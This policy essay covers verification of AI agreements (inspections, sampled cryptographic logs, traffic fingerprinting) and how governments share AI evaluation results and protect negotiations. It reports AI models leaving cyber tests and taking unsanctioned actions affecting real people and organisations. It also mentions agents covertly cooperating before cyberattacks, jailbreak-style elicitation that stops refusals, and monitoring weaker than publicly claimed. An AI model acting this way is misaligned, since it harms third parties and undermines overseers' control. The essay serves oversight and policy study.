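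The naval treaty of 1922, whose ratio Hughes negotiated with the help of decoded telegrams, fits the theory well. It had no inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them by ordinary means. The same powers never agreed on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that visitors would discover how far its stocks had run down, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A government that is behind in AI may have a similar reason to refuse inspections, since they could reveal that its server halls are half-empty.

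In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

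The historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few arms races that Coe and Vaynman chose. Their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how expensive the races were, but gives little indication of how much of the expense came from this trade-off. They also assume in their model that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They admit that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, and a data centre with idle chips and unusual jobs could produce many.

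The trade-off is worse when a weapon looks like something harmless and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI has the first problem because the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed, though it is more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence. Governments have more influence over the second problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors are less likely to see military secrets by accident.

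### Which research rivals can share

Before anyone negotiates access to a real site, researchers from rival countries may work together on the methods. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess how risky that is in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identify four risks: joint work may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets of national importance, or give someone an opening to do harm. They then consider four areas of research:

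| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, unless a method reveals unknown properties of a model | Small if the check covers only claims that both sides already know | Possible, especially about hardware and site security | Hidden backdoors in the tools |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Unlikely, since they write down existing knowledge | Small | Avoidable by choosing the topic | States or companies may bend standards in their own favour |
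| Shared infrastructure, such as software or computing clusters | Possible, because it can serve other research | Limited, since both sides use it and can watch each other | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluation methods | Little direct effect | Techniques that draw out a model's full abilities may also improve it | High for subjects such as cyberattacks | Joint tests may need access to models and testing systems |

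Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification is easier because it confirms a claim that somebody has already made. An inspector who checks whether a company trained a model on a declared set of data gets a yes or no answer, while an investigator trying to find out what data the company used has to look at everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified cameras of limited resolution.

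These ratings are expert judgements, and the comparison deliberately leaves out how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. They also concern research, and two university teams can work on a way to count computing operations without mentioning a real data centre. But officials who want to use the method have to discuss its accuracy in particular data centres, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors at those sites could learn about the hardware and its weaknesses.

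Hidden backdoors are a risk specific to building tools together. A state that helps write the software for a monitoring device could leave in a flaw that only it knows about, and later use it to look compliant while cheating. Baker and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which the inspecting side hides functions for spying or sabotage in the device. They recommend simple designs that anyone can examine, as do Bucknall and colleagues, who also propose large rewards for people who find flaws. An open design doesn't prove that the installed device matches it, so Baker and colleagues would also let the inspected state scan every device and take some apart.

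### What the proposals would disclose

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Most therefore involve substantial disclosure before any sophisticated technology comes into use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors check chips in person. Operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use nobody could verify. Especially sensitive sites could give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automatic checks. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that opposes building superintelligence, would place auditors inside some organisations, including former AI laboratories. Reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential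 as possible, but the auditors would still know it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes lighter inspections, limited to the largest clusters to protect trade secrets.

Engineers have tried to reduce the information inspectors receive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for the point where a data centre's traffic enters and leaves. The device computes fingerprints, which are short strings of characters, from all the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors. It also evens out the timing and rewrites technical fields in which the operator could hide a message. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal going to the inspectors, so the operator can check that they receive nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other,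 which removes one place for a backdoor.

| Approach | What inspectors receive | What they would not see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors, as in the draft treaty | Direct observation of chips and buildings | Parts of especially sensitive sites | Less certainty at those sites |
| Inspections of the largest clusters only | The same, at fewer places | Everything smaller | Violations spread over smaller sites |
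| Records kept by the chips, one option in Baker and colleagues | Signed certificates or a pass or fail | Weights, data and code | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Traffic fingerprints, as in Cankaya and colleagues | Fingerprints, and the results of later checks | The traffic itself | A hidden job can still run if its results don't leave over the monitored cables |
| Power readings | Electricity use over time | Jobs, code and chip settings | A meter cannot tell whether the declared job ran |

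The verification approaches that reveal the least information are not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), checking jobs in detail through protected areas on AI chips still needs research and development before governments can rely on it. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress. An early agreement would therefore have to rely more on people, who would remember what they saw.

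Baker and colleagues recommend six kinds of verification, one of which is spying. National intelligence services would use human sources, interception and hacking to look for hidden data centres. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include hacking or interception. Verification by spying has a precedent in the first US–Soviet arms limitation agreements of 1972, which barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. A similar clause on AI would require the two sides to say which kinds of spying they would tolerate, though it would not protect a spy who read delegates' email.

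### Checking a log without reading it

Cryptography lets inspectors check a record without seeing most of it. Suppose a state keeps a log of the jobs in its data centres over a year. It divides the log into 1,000 entries that each cover the same amount of computing time, and the check goes as follows:

1. The state adds a secret random number to each entry and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. It gives the inspectors the 1,000 fingerprints. They can't work back to the entries, and the state can't change an entry later without changing its fingerprint.
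2. Both sides then choose entries at random, using a procedure that neither can steer.
3. The state shows the chosen entries with their random numbers. The inspectors recompute the fingerprints and compare them.
4. The inspectors test whether the jobs really took place as described, for example by running part of a job again.

Without the secret random numbers, an inspector could guess likely entries, such as "customer service, 4,000 chips", and see whether the fingerprints matched. The state must also hand over the fingerprints before it learns which entries will be sampled. Otherwise, it could make those entries true and invent the rest.

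Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries are false. The first check misses them with a probability of 980/1,000, the second with 979/999, and so on. Multiplying 50 such fractions gives 0.355, so 50 checks have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. With 150 checks, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. It falls quickly when there are fewer false entries:

| False entries in 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one with 50 checks | With 150 checks |
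|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 96% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% |

The entries should cover equal amounts of computing time. If a state disguised one big training run as a single entry among 1,000, 150 checks would probably miss it. If the entries were equal in size, a run that used 2 per cent of the year's computing would fill 20 of them, and 150 checks would probably expose it.

When there are many records, the chance of catching a false one depends mainly on the share that is false and the number of checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they open. If they recognised only four out of five, 50 checks in the example would succeed about 56 per cent of the time instead of 65.

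Inspectors who check 50 or 150 of the 1,000 entries leave the rest unopened, but they still learn what the opened entries contain unless the checking takes place in a secure room. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing cluster that the inspecting side supplies and operates, inside a building where the inspected state controls everything that leaves. The two sides could then agree to let out only "match" or "no match", so the inspectors would learn almost nothing about the jobs.

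Checking a log cannot uncover a job that the state left out of it. The inspectors draw their sample from the 1,000 fingerprints, and an omitted job has none, so they would miss it even if they opened every entry.

To look for omissions in the log, inspectors need a figure for total chip-hours from another source. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 5.4 million, the other 1.8 million may have gone to maintenance, idle time or a secret training run. To tell these apart, the inspectors have to ask about repairs, spare capacity and electricity use, which the log was supposed to keep private.

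A power meter helps, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows how much the operator still controls, including the chips' clock speed, idle state and numerical formats. The analysis must also assume that the declared work took place, which the sampled log tests. The two methods therefore complement each other, but neither can find a data centre that the state has never declared.

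### Inspectors with two employers

Inspections have worked for decades where states trusted the rules on secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A separate commission handles disputes over leaks. During a short-notice inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Inspectors can set their chemical analysis software to report only substances on the treaty's lists, so a company's other products remain secret.

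Protecting confidential information can weaken verification. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample collected in the United States be sent abroad for testing, so inspectors cannot have a foreign laboratory check the results. The convention's confidentiality rules also bind only the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), its staff and its members, so they offered no protection against the Russian officers with an antenna outside OPCW headquarters in 2018.

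The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much material they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of facilities and install surveillance. The agency classifies what it learns as safeguards information and limits who may see it. A state can reject individual inspectors. It can also insist that inspectors examine its most sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the agency never holds a copy. The same arrangement would suit a data centre's network plans.

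The IAEA's weak point is its reporting. It sends confidential reports to the 35 governments on its board, and news agencies often obtain the ones on Iran within hours. Iranian officials have also accused the agency for years of letting the names of nuclear scientists reach Israel. The accusation is unproven, but it has given Iran an argument against inspections. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if it reported a suspicious data centre to a board that included the host country's competitors.

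UN weapons inspections in Iraq were also used for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and to help the IAEA with the nuclear one. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts. Iraq hid material, and UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi communications with help from several countries. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi security services for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden equipment in the relay stations for the UN's monitoring cameras without UNSCOM's knowledge.

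Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors investigating the concealment had to examine his security too, while the US government was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying that the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials saw the resulting obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

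Coe and Vaynman believe that without this conflict between openness and security, the United States and Iraq could have avoided the 2003 war. This is probably too strong, because Iraq had lied about its biological weapons until 1995, which gave Washington other reasons for distrust, and some scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that the weapons were gone. But the spying did make matters worse by confirming what Iraq had always said about the inspectors.

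In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. That is a sensible precaution, but two governments negotiating alone may have no international staff. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, each state sent its own inspectors to the other. If the United States and China follow this pattern, each will have to assume that some visitors to its data centres report to an intelligence service.

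### Secrets in the talks themselves

The cryptography and secure rooms that can protect a data centre's contents during an inspection can't protect the negotiations over how inspections should work. Those negotiations take place months or years earlier, in ordinary meeting rooms and over email, and much of what negotiators reveal in them isn't in any declaration.

A delegation that accepts power meters everywhere except in two buildings shows the other side which buildings matter most. The draft treaty's lighter rules for sensitive sites would create the same problem, because someone would have to list those sites. A delegation that insists on inspecting 5-megawatt data centres may reveal that its satellites cannot find them. If it suddenly drops the demand, the other side may wonder what new source of intelligence it has.

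The number of inspections a government will accept is sensitive information. In 1963 the American government wanted at least seven a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet government offered no more than three. The eventual treaty did not cover underground tests. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and inspections also offered opportunities to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. A delegation that learns the other side's private figure knows how far that side will compromise and roughly how much cheating it expects to miss.

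The experts also have to explain to each other how someone could cheat, which produces a list of tricks that a cheater could use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published research on verification could guide evaders, but Bucknall and colleagues want verification tools developed in the open so that outsiders can find hidden backdoors.

The two recommendations suit different material. The log check still works when its design is public, because it relies on secret random numbers and an unpredictable sample. Experts can publish that kind of design and invite people to break it. A list of blind spots in a particular hall's cameras, or a chip flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, only helps people who want to cheat or break in. Such material, along with each side's estimates of what it can detect, should stay among the few people who need it.

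Experts can also put off disclosing real sites by practising on an invented one. From 2007 the British and Norwegian governments worked on a way to confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the inspected nuclear power, and a harmless radioactive source stood in for the warhead. The two teams built a device that measured the source and showed only a red or green light. They could discuss every part of it freely because neither the warhead nor the inspected base was real. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test traffic monitors and sampled logs in a small data centre built for the purpose, without disclosing real network plans until their governments had decided whether they wanted an agreement.

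## Sharing evaluation results between governments

Testers have to work with real AI models, so their reports contain secrets. Governments still have good reasons to share these reports, because few can test the most capable models themselves, and a model that helps people break into computers in one country will do the same in another.

### What an evaluation report contains

Most published reports begin with scores. In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic at first gave it only to a small group of mostly American companies. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of the model's announcement. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No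 model could solve any of these challenges before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

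The full record behind such a summary is much larger. It includes the tasks, the transcripts of everything the model read, wrote and did, and any flaws that turned up. It also includes the testers' methods for drawing out a capability, which specialists call elicitation. Testers may give the model better tools, let it work for longer, or remove the safeguards that normally make it refuse. Each part is useful to different people:

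| Part of the report | A rival state | A criminal | A competing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | How far ahead the developer is, and which model to steal | Whether the model is worth the trouble of getting access | Where its own model stands, before investors know |
| Tasks | Which attacks the testing government worries about | Practice exercises | Training material that would raise its own scores |
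| Elicitation methods | More ability from models it already has | A way past the safeguards | Free engineering work |
| Transcripts | Worked attacks, which it could use to train its own model | Instructions | Examples of how the rival model solves problems |
| Flaws found | Ways into foreign networks until somebody repairs them | The same, and something to sell | Weaknesses in a rival's safeguards |

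Leaked tasks also spoil the test, because developers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The institute would then have to write new ones.

Transcripts are the hardest part of evaluation results to check before sharing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, after a mistake in the set-up, got out of cyber tests and into other organisations' systems. A transcript of such a run may contain details of a victim who never agreed to take part. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Automatic filtering left 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, which is more than officials could read before sharing them.

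Preparing to share can be useful, though. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while putting together transcripts for METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced models. The company's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

### Dividing up an invented report

Suppose state A's institute tests Model X three weeks before its release. In its normal set-up, the model takes over a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts. The testers then add a program that keeps notes and divides the work among several copies of the model, and they find a prompt that stops it from refusing. It now succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. It also discovers a flaw in a common make of office router that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

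Once the developer has released the model, state A could divide the report like this:

| Part | Who gets it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The result of 6 in 10, the computing budget and the limits of the test | Everyone | Companies need to know how urgently to improve their defences |
| A general description of the tasks, the scoring rules and the testing software | The network of institutes | Other institutes can build comparable tests |
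| The simulated network, the note-keeping program and step-by-step results | One ally | The ally can repeat the test |
| The words that stop the model refusing | The developer, and otherwise nobody | Only the developer can fix the problem |
| Full transcripts | Nobody, though the ally's testers may read a selection on A's premises | Nobody can check them all for dangerous or private material |
| The router flaw | The manufacturer and A's own cyber-defence agency | Anyone else could use it before the repair is ready |

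The ally's testing is useful because it makes the estimate more precise. If its testers make 30 more attempts and succeed in 18, the combined success rate is still 60 per cent, but the plausible range narrows from 26–88 per cent to 43–75 per cent. The testers don't need the secret wording that gets past the safeguards, because the developer can give them a version of the model without safeguards.

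State A would be wise to leave the 1-in-10 result out of the public summary at first. Anyone who saw both figures would know that a better set-up makes the model six times as successful, and would look for that set-up.

The router flaw is the most awkward item, because the ally's ministries may use the same router. If A says nothing until the repair is ready, it leaves any that do exposed for weeks. If A explains the flaw, the ally's intelligence service could use it against somebody else. A could advise the ally to cut the routers' management pages off from the internet without saying why, though a good engineer might guess the reason.

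Before a model is released, even the headline result of its evaluation is sensitive. It would help competitors and investors, and criminals would learn which model to wait for. A government might still share the result with an ally, but it probably should not share it with a whole network of governments.

### Thurnherr's two questions

That division largely follows a framework in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), which covers sharing with an international network of institutes. For information that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. Under the framework, an institute should share the information with the network if both answers are clearly no. If either answer is yes, it should not share the information with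 the network for now, though it might give it to a trusted ally. Less clear cases are decided individually.

The result is three tiers:

- **"No Brainers"** include standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and testing software such as Inspect, which AISI gives away.
- **The "Gray Area"** includes preliminary research, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed testing methods, and results that institutes share after a model's release, even if they did the testing before it.
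- **"High Trust" information** includes test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and secrets such as model weights.

A test result can move to a lower security tier on the day the model is released, because a competitor can then run its own tests and a leak would reveal less.

One reason for caution is that the risk of losing a document rises with the number of governments that hold it. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss is about 4 per cent with two holders and 18 per cent with ten. The governments that would gain most from shared results may also have the least money for security.

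Thurnherr's other concern is that companies will stop cooperating. An institute that cannot compel a company to hand over information depends on the company's goodwill, and often doesn't know what to ask for. If the institute shares the company's secrets too widely, the company can tell it less. Sharing would then leave every government worse informed. Thurnherr adds that this argument is weaker if institutes gain legal powers.

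### Mythos as a test of the framework

Mythos Preview's abilities alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so the Chinese government had to rely on published results, such as AISI's, and on whatever its own agencies could find out.

AISI went further than sharing its results with the network and published them. It withheld the most useful material, but its charts still had practical value. One showed that the model's performance kept improving up to the largest budget AISI allowed, 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, repeated Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. An attacker could see the same chart as a reason to raise more money. Thurnherr expected this kind of difficulty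 and recommended splitting the categories more finely.

Results also go out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could handle was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and officials take six months to clear a result for an ally, the best models will by then handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Officials should therefore decide quickly whether to share scores, which also stop being sensitive fairly soon. An elicitation method may work on the next model too, so institutes should keep it secret for longer.

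Thurnherr's framework barely covers the case in which a home government overrules both the institute and the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. An ally whose tests depended on access to the model would suddenly have lost that access.

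On 26 June the government returned to tiered access, letting a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). Four days later it lifted the restrictions altogether.

The EU's attempts to get access show how many people have to agree:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring | The European Commission asks for access to Mythos for weeks without success, while OpenAI shares its own cyber model with the EU (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*) |
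| June | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a source tells Agence Europe that secure arrangements must come first |
| 1 July | The Commission says the offer has not yet led to actual access, after the American ban (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)) |
| 2 August | The EU gains powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models |
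| September | ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that a Commission spokesperson had said the new powers would secure access "if needed". The powers may have helped, but Anthropic made its offer before they took effect. The American ban and the lack of security arrangements look like bigger obstacles.

ENISA's results may be hard to compare with Britain's. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration the agency is testing. A model with its safeguards on will score lower in a hacking test than the same model without them, and an official who sees only the two scores could mistake the gap for a disagreement between institutes.

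One case has tested the fear that publicity will drive companies away. On 4 August AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. The disclosure embarrassed both sides, but Anthropic kept cooperating. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October alongside an independent report from AISI. This is only modest evidence against Thurnherr's argument, because AISI had exposed bad behaviour and no trade secrets, and Anthropic might have reacted differently to a leak of its training methods.

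No government appears to have announced sharing test results on Mythos with another, though Britain and the United States may have done so privately. The testing practices that Washington and Beijing plan to exchange mostly belong in Thurnherr's lowest tier, so each side can describe how it tests without revealing what it found.

### What governments have agreed so far

The institutes' network has no treaty. At its first meeting, members promised to share research findings, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", so each member decides whether to share the information it holds.

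The joint tests run by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have avoided most of the difficult questions about sharing results. In the first round, in late 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The tests covered general knowledge, several languages and whether the model made things up when summarising a text. Later rounds in 2025 covered safeguards in ten languages and then AI agents, including agents working on cybersecurity tasks. The main purpose was to find out why different teams get different results from the same test. This work is useful, and a spy who stole all of it would learn little that the members did not intend to publish.

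More sensitive results pass between pairs of governments. Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to carry out at least one joint test. That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and later published summaries. This closely matches Thurnherr's tiers, in which a trusted ally is involved before release and the public is informed later. But the agreements with the companies were voluntary, and those between governments can lapse after a change of government.

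Article 78 of the EU's AI Act legally requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. ENISA therefore cannot share a result on Mythos 5 with an institute in Asia or Africa solely because both belong to the same network.

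Bodies that collect other people's test results are attractive targets for hackers, and rules do not keep hackers out. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the EU, disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the material appeared online the next month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that data had been stolen, but warned the companies that it might have been. There appears to be no public report of a similar theft from an AI safety institute.

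An institute that lost results like this would face the same problem as the medicines agency. It could deny that a forged passage was genuine, but it could not easily prove the forgery without publishing the real passage.

### Originator control

Governments usually share sensitive information under originator control, the rule that whoever supplied it decides whether it may be shared further. If the British institute gives Canada a test result, Canada may not give it to France without Britain's consent. American agencies mark such documents ORCON, and EU rules forbid releasing the EU's most sensitive documents without the originator's consent.

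Governments are more willing to share evaluation results under originator control, which requires a recipient to get the originator's consent before passing a document on. Consent is harder to get when a report has several originators. A company may have supplied details of the model, an American institute the tasks and a British one the transcripts, and each can block the release of its part. The recipient may then be able to pass on the conclusion but not the evidence for it. An official who urgently needs to warn a third country must first reach all the originators, possibly outside working hours.

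*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and the book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), both by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, examine what happens when an international body can receive secrets and keep them. A government that knows another state is breaking the rules may want to expose the violation, but the evidence would reveal how its spies obtained it. If the government can only publish the evidence or stay silent, it often stays silent. It has another option if an international organisation can analyse the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

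In "The Disclosure Dilemma," Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other things changed in the same years, including the end of the Cold War, so better secrecy was probably not the only cause. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, describes a similar pattern in trade disputes and war crimes trials, which makes the argument more convincing.

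For AI, the argument favours a body with secure systems, vetted staff and penalties for leaks over a loose network that exchanges documents. Thurnherr judged that the present network was not, "in its current state", the best place for detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments with the best intelligence gain quiet influence over what the organisation looks into, because they choose what to submit. In AI that would favour the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and to a lesser extent Britain.

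### What readers of the public version miss

Withholding evidence can leave allies with the wrong conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models and gave METR a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of whether the models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

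A foreign ministry with only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than the people who had seen the examples did, and might have trusted a safeguard that METR doubted.

METR studied the same report again in November, this time to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

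METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

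There is a serious reason for secrecy, but critics object that secrecy also protects the people whom the tests are supposed to hold to account. The company decides what to black out, and one paragraph can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. Governments also withhold information. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but chose not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). An ally without a private copy cannot tell which American test results would count as alarming.

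The June order against Anthropic was not public either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position (Mondaq, a legal news service). If that is right, officials withheld written evidence from the company that could have fixed the problem.

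The objection to secrecy is strong for conclusions, sample sizes and thresholds, which give an attacker little, but weak for working attacks and unrepaired flaws. Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the survey evidence alone, and accepted it only because other evidence supported it.

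METR can easily reduce some of the harm from redactions by disclosing whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Governments could attach a similar statement to the results they give allies. A sentence such as "the withheld transcripts make us more worried than the score suggests" would let an ally know to ask for more without revealing any technique.

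Sharing evaluation results between governments works only if somebody independent can see everything. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact confidential details, as the November reports showed, and METR depends on the companies for access. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is somewhat reassuring.

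For results that governments hold, the equivalent would be a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material and publishes reports with asterisks where passages have been removed. This arrangement depends on the government's willingness to release the reports. The committee finished its report on Russian interference before the December 2019 general election, but the public did not see it until July 2020.

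## How a meeting can be protected

A meeting needs different protection at each stage, because a search of the meeting room does nothing about an email that a delegate answered months earlier. The US agency CISA warns senior officials in its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) that "no single solution eliminates all risks". There is good evidence for a few measures, mostly those that protect accounts, but no published evidence for several of the most conspicuous ones, such as throwing away phones.

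### Invitations and accounts

The easiest measure is to confirm an invitation through a second channel. Russian intelligence hackers have taken over thousands of messaging accounts, according to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026). The agencies advise anyone who receives an unexpected message to contact the sender another way before giving out information.

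Checking an invitation through a second channel takes one phone call, but the delegate has to choose that channel. The Belgrade attackers used two channels, so a target who compared them would have felt reassured. A number from an old business card is safer than one in the invitation. Organisers can help by announcing early that they will never ask a guest for a code, a password or the address of a web page.

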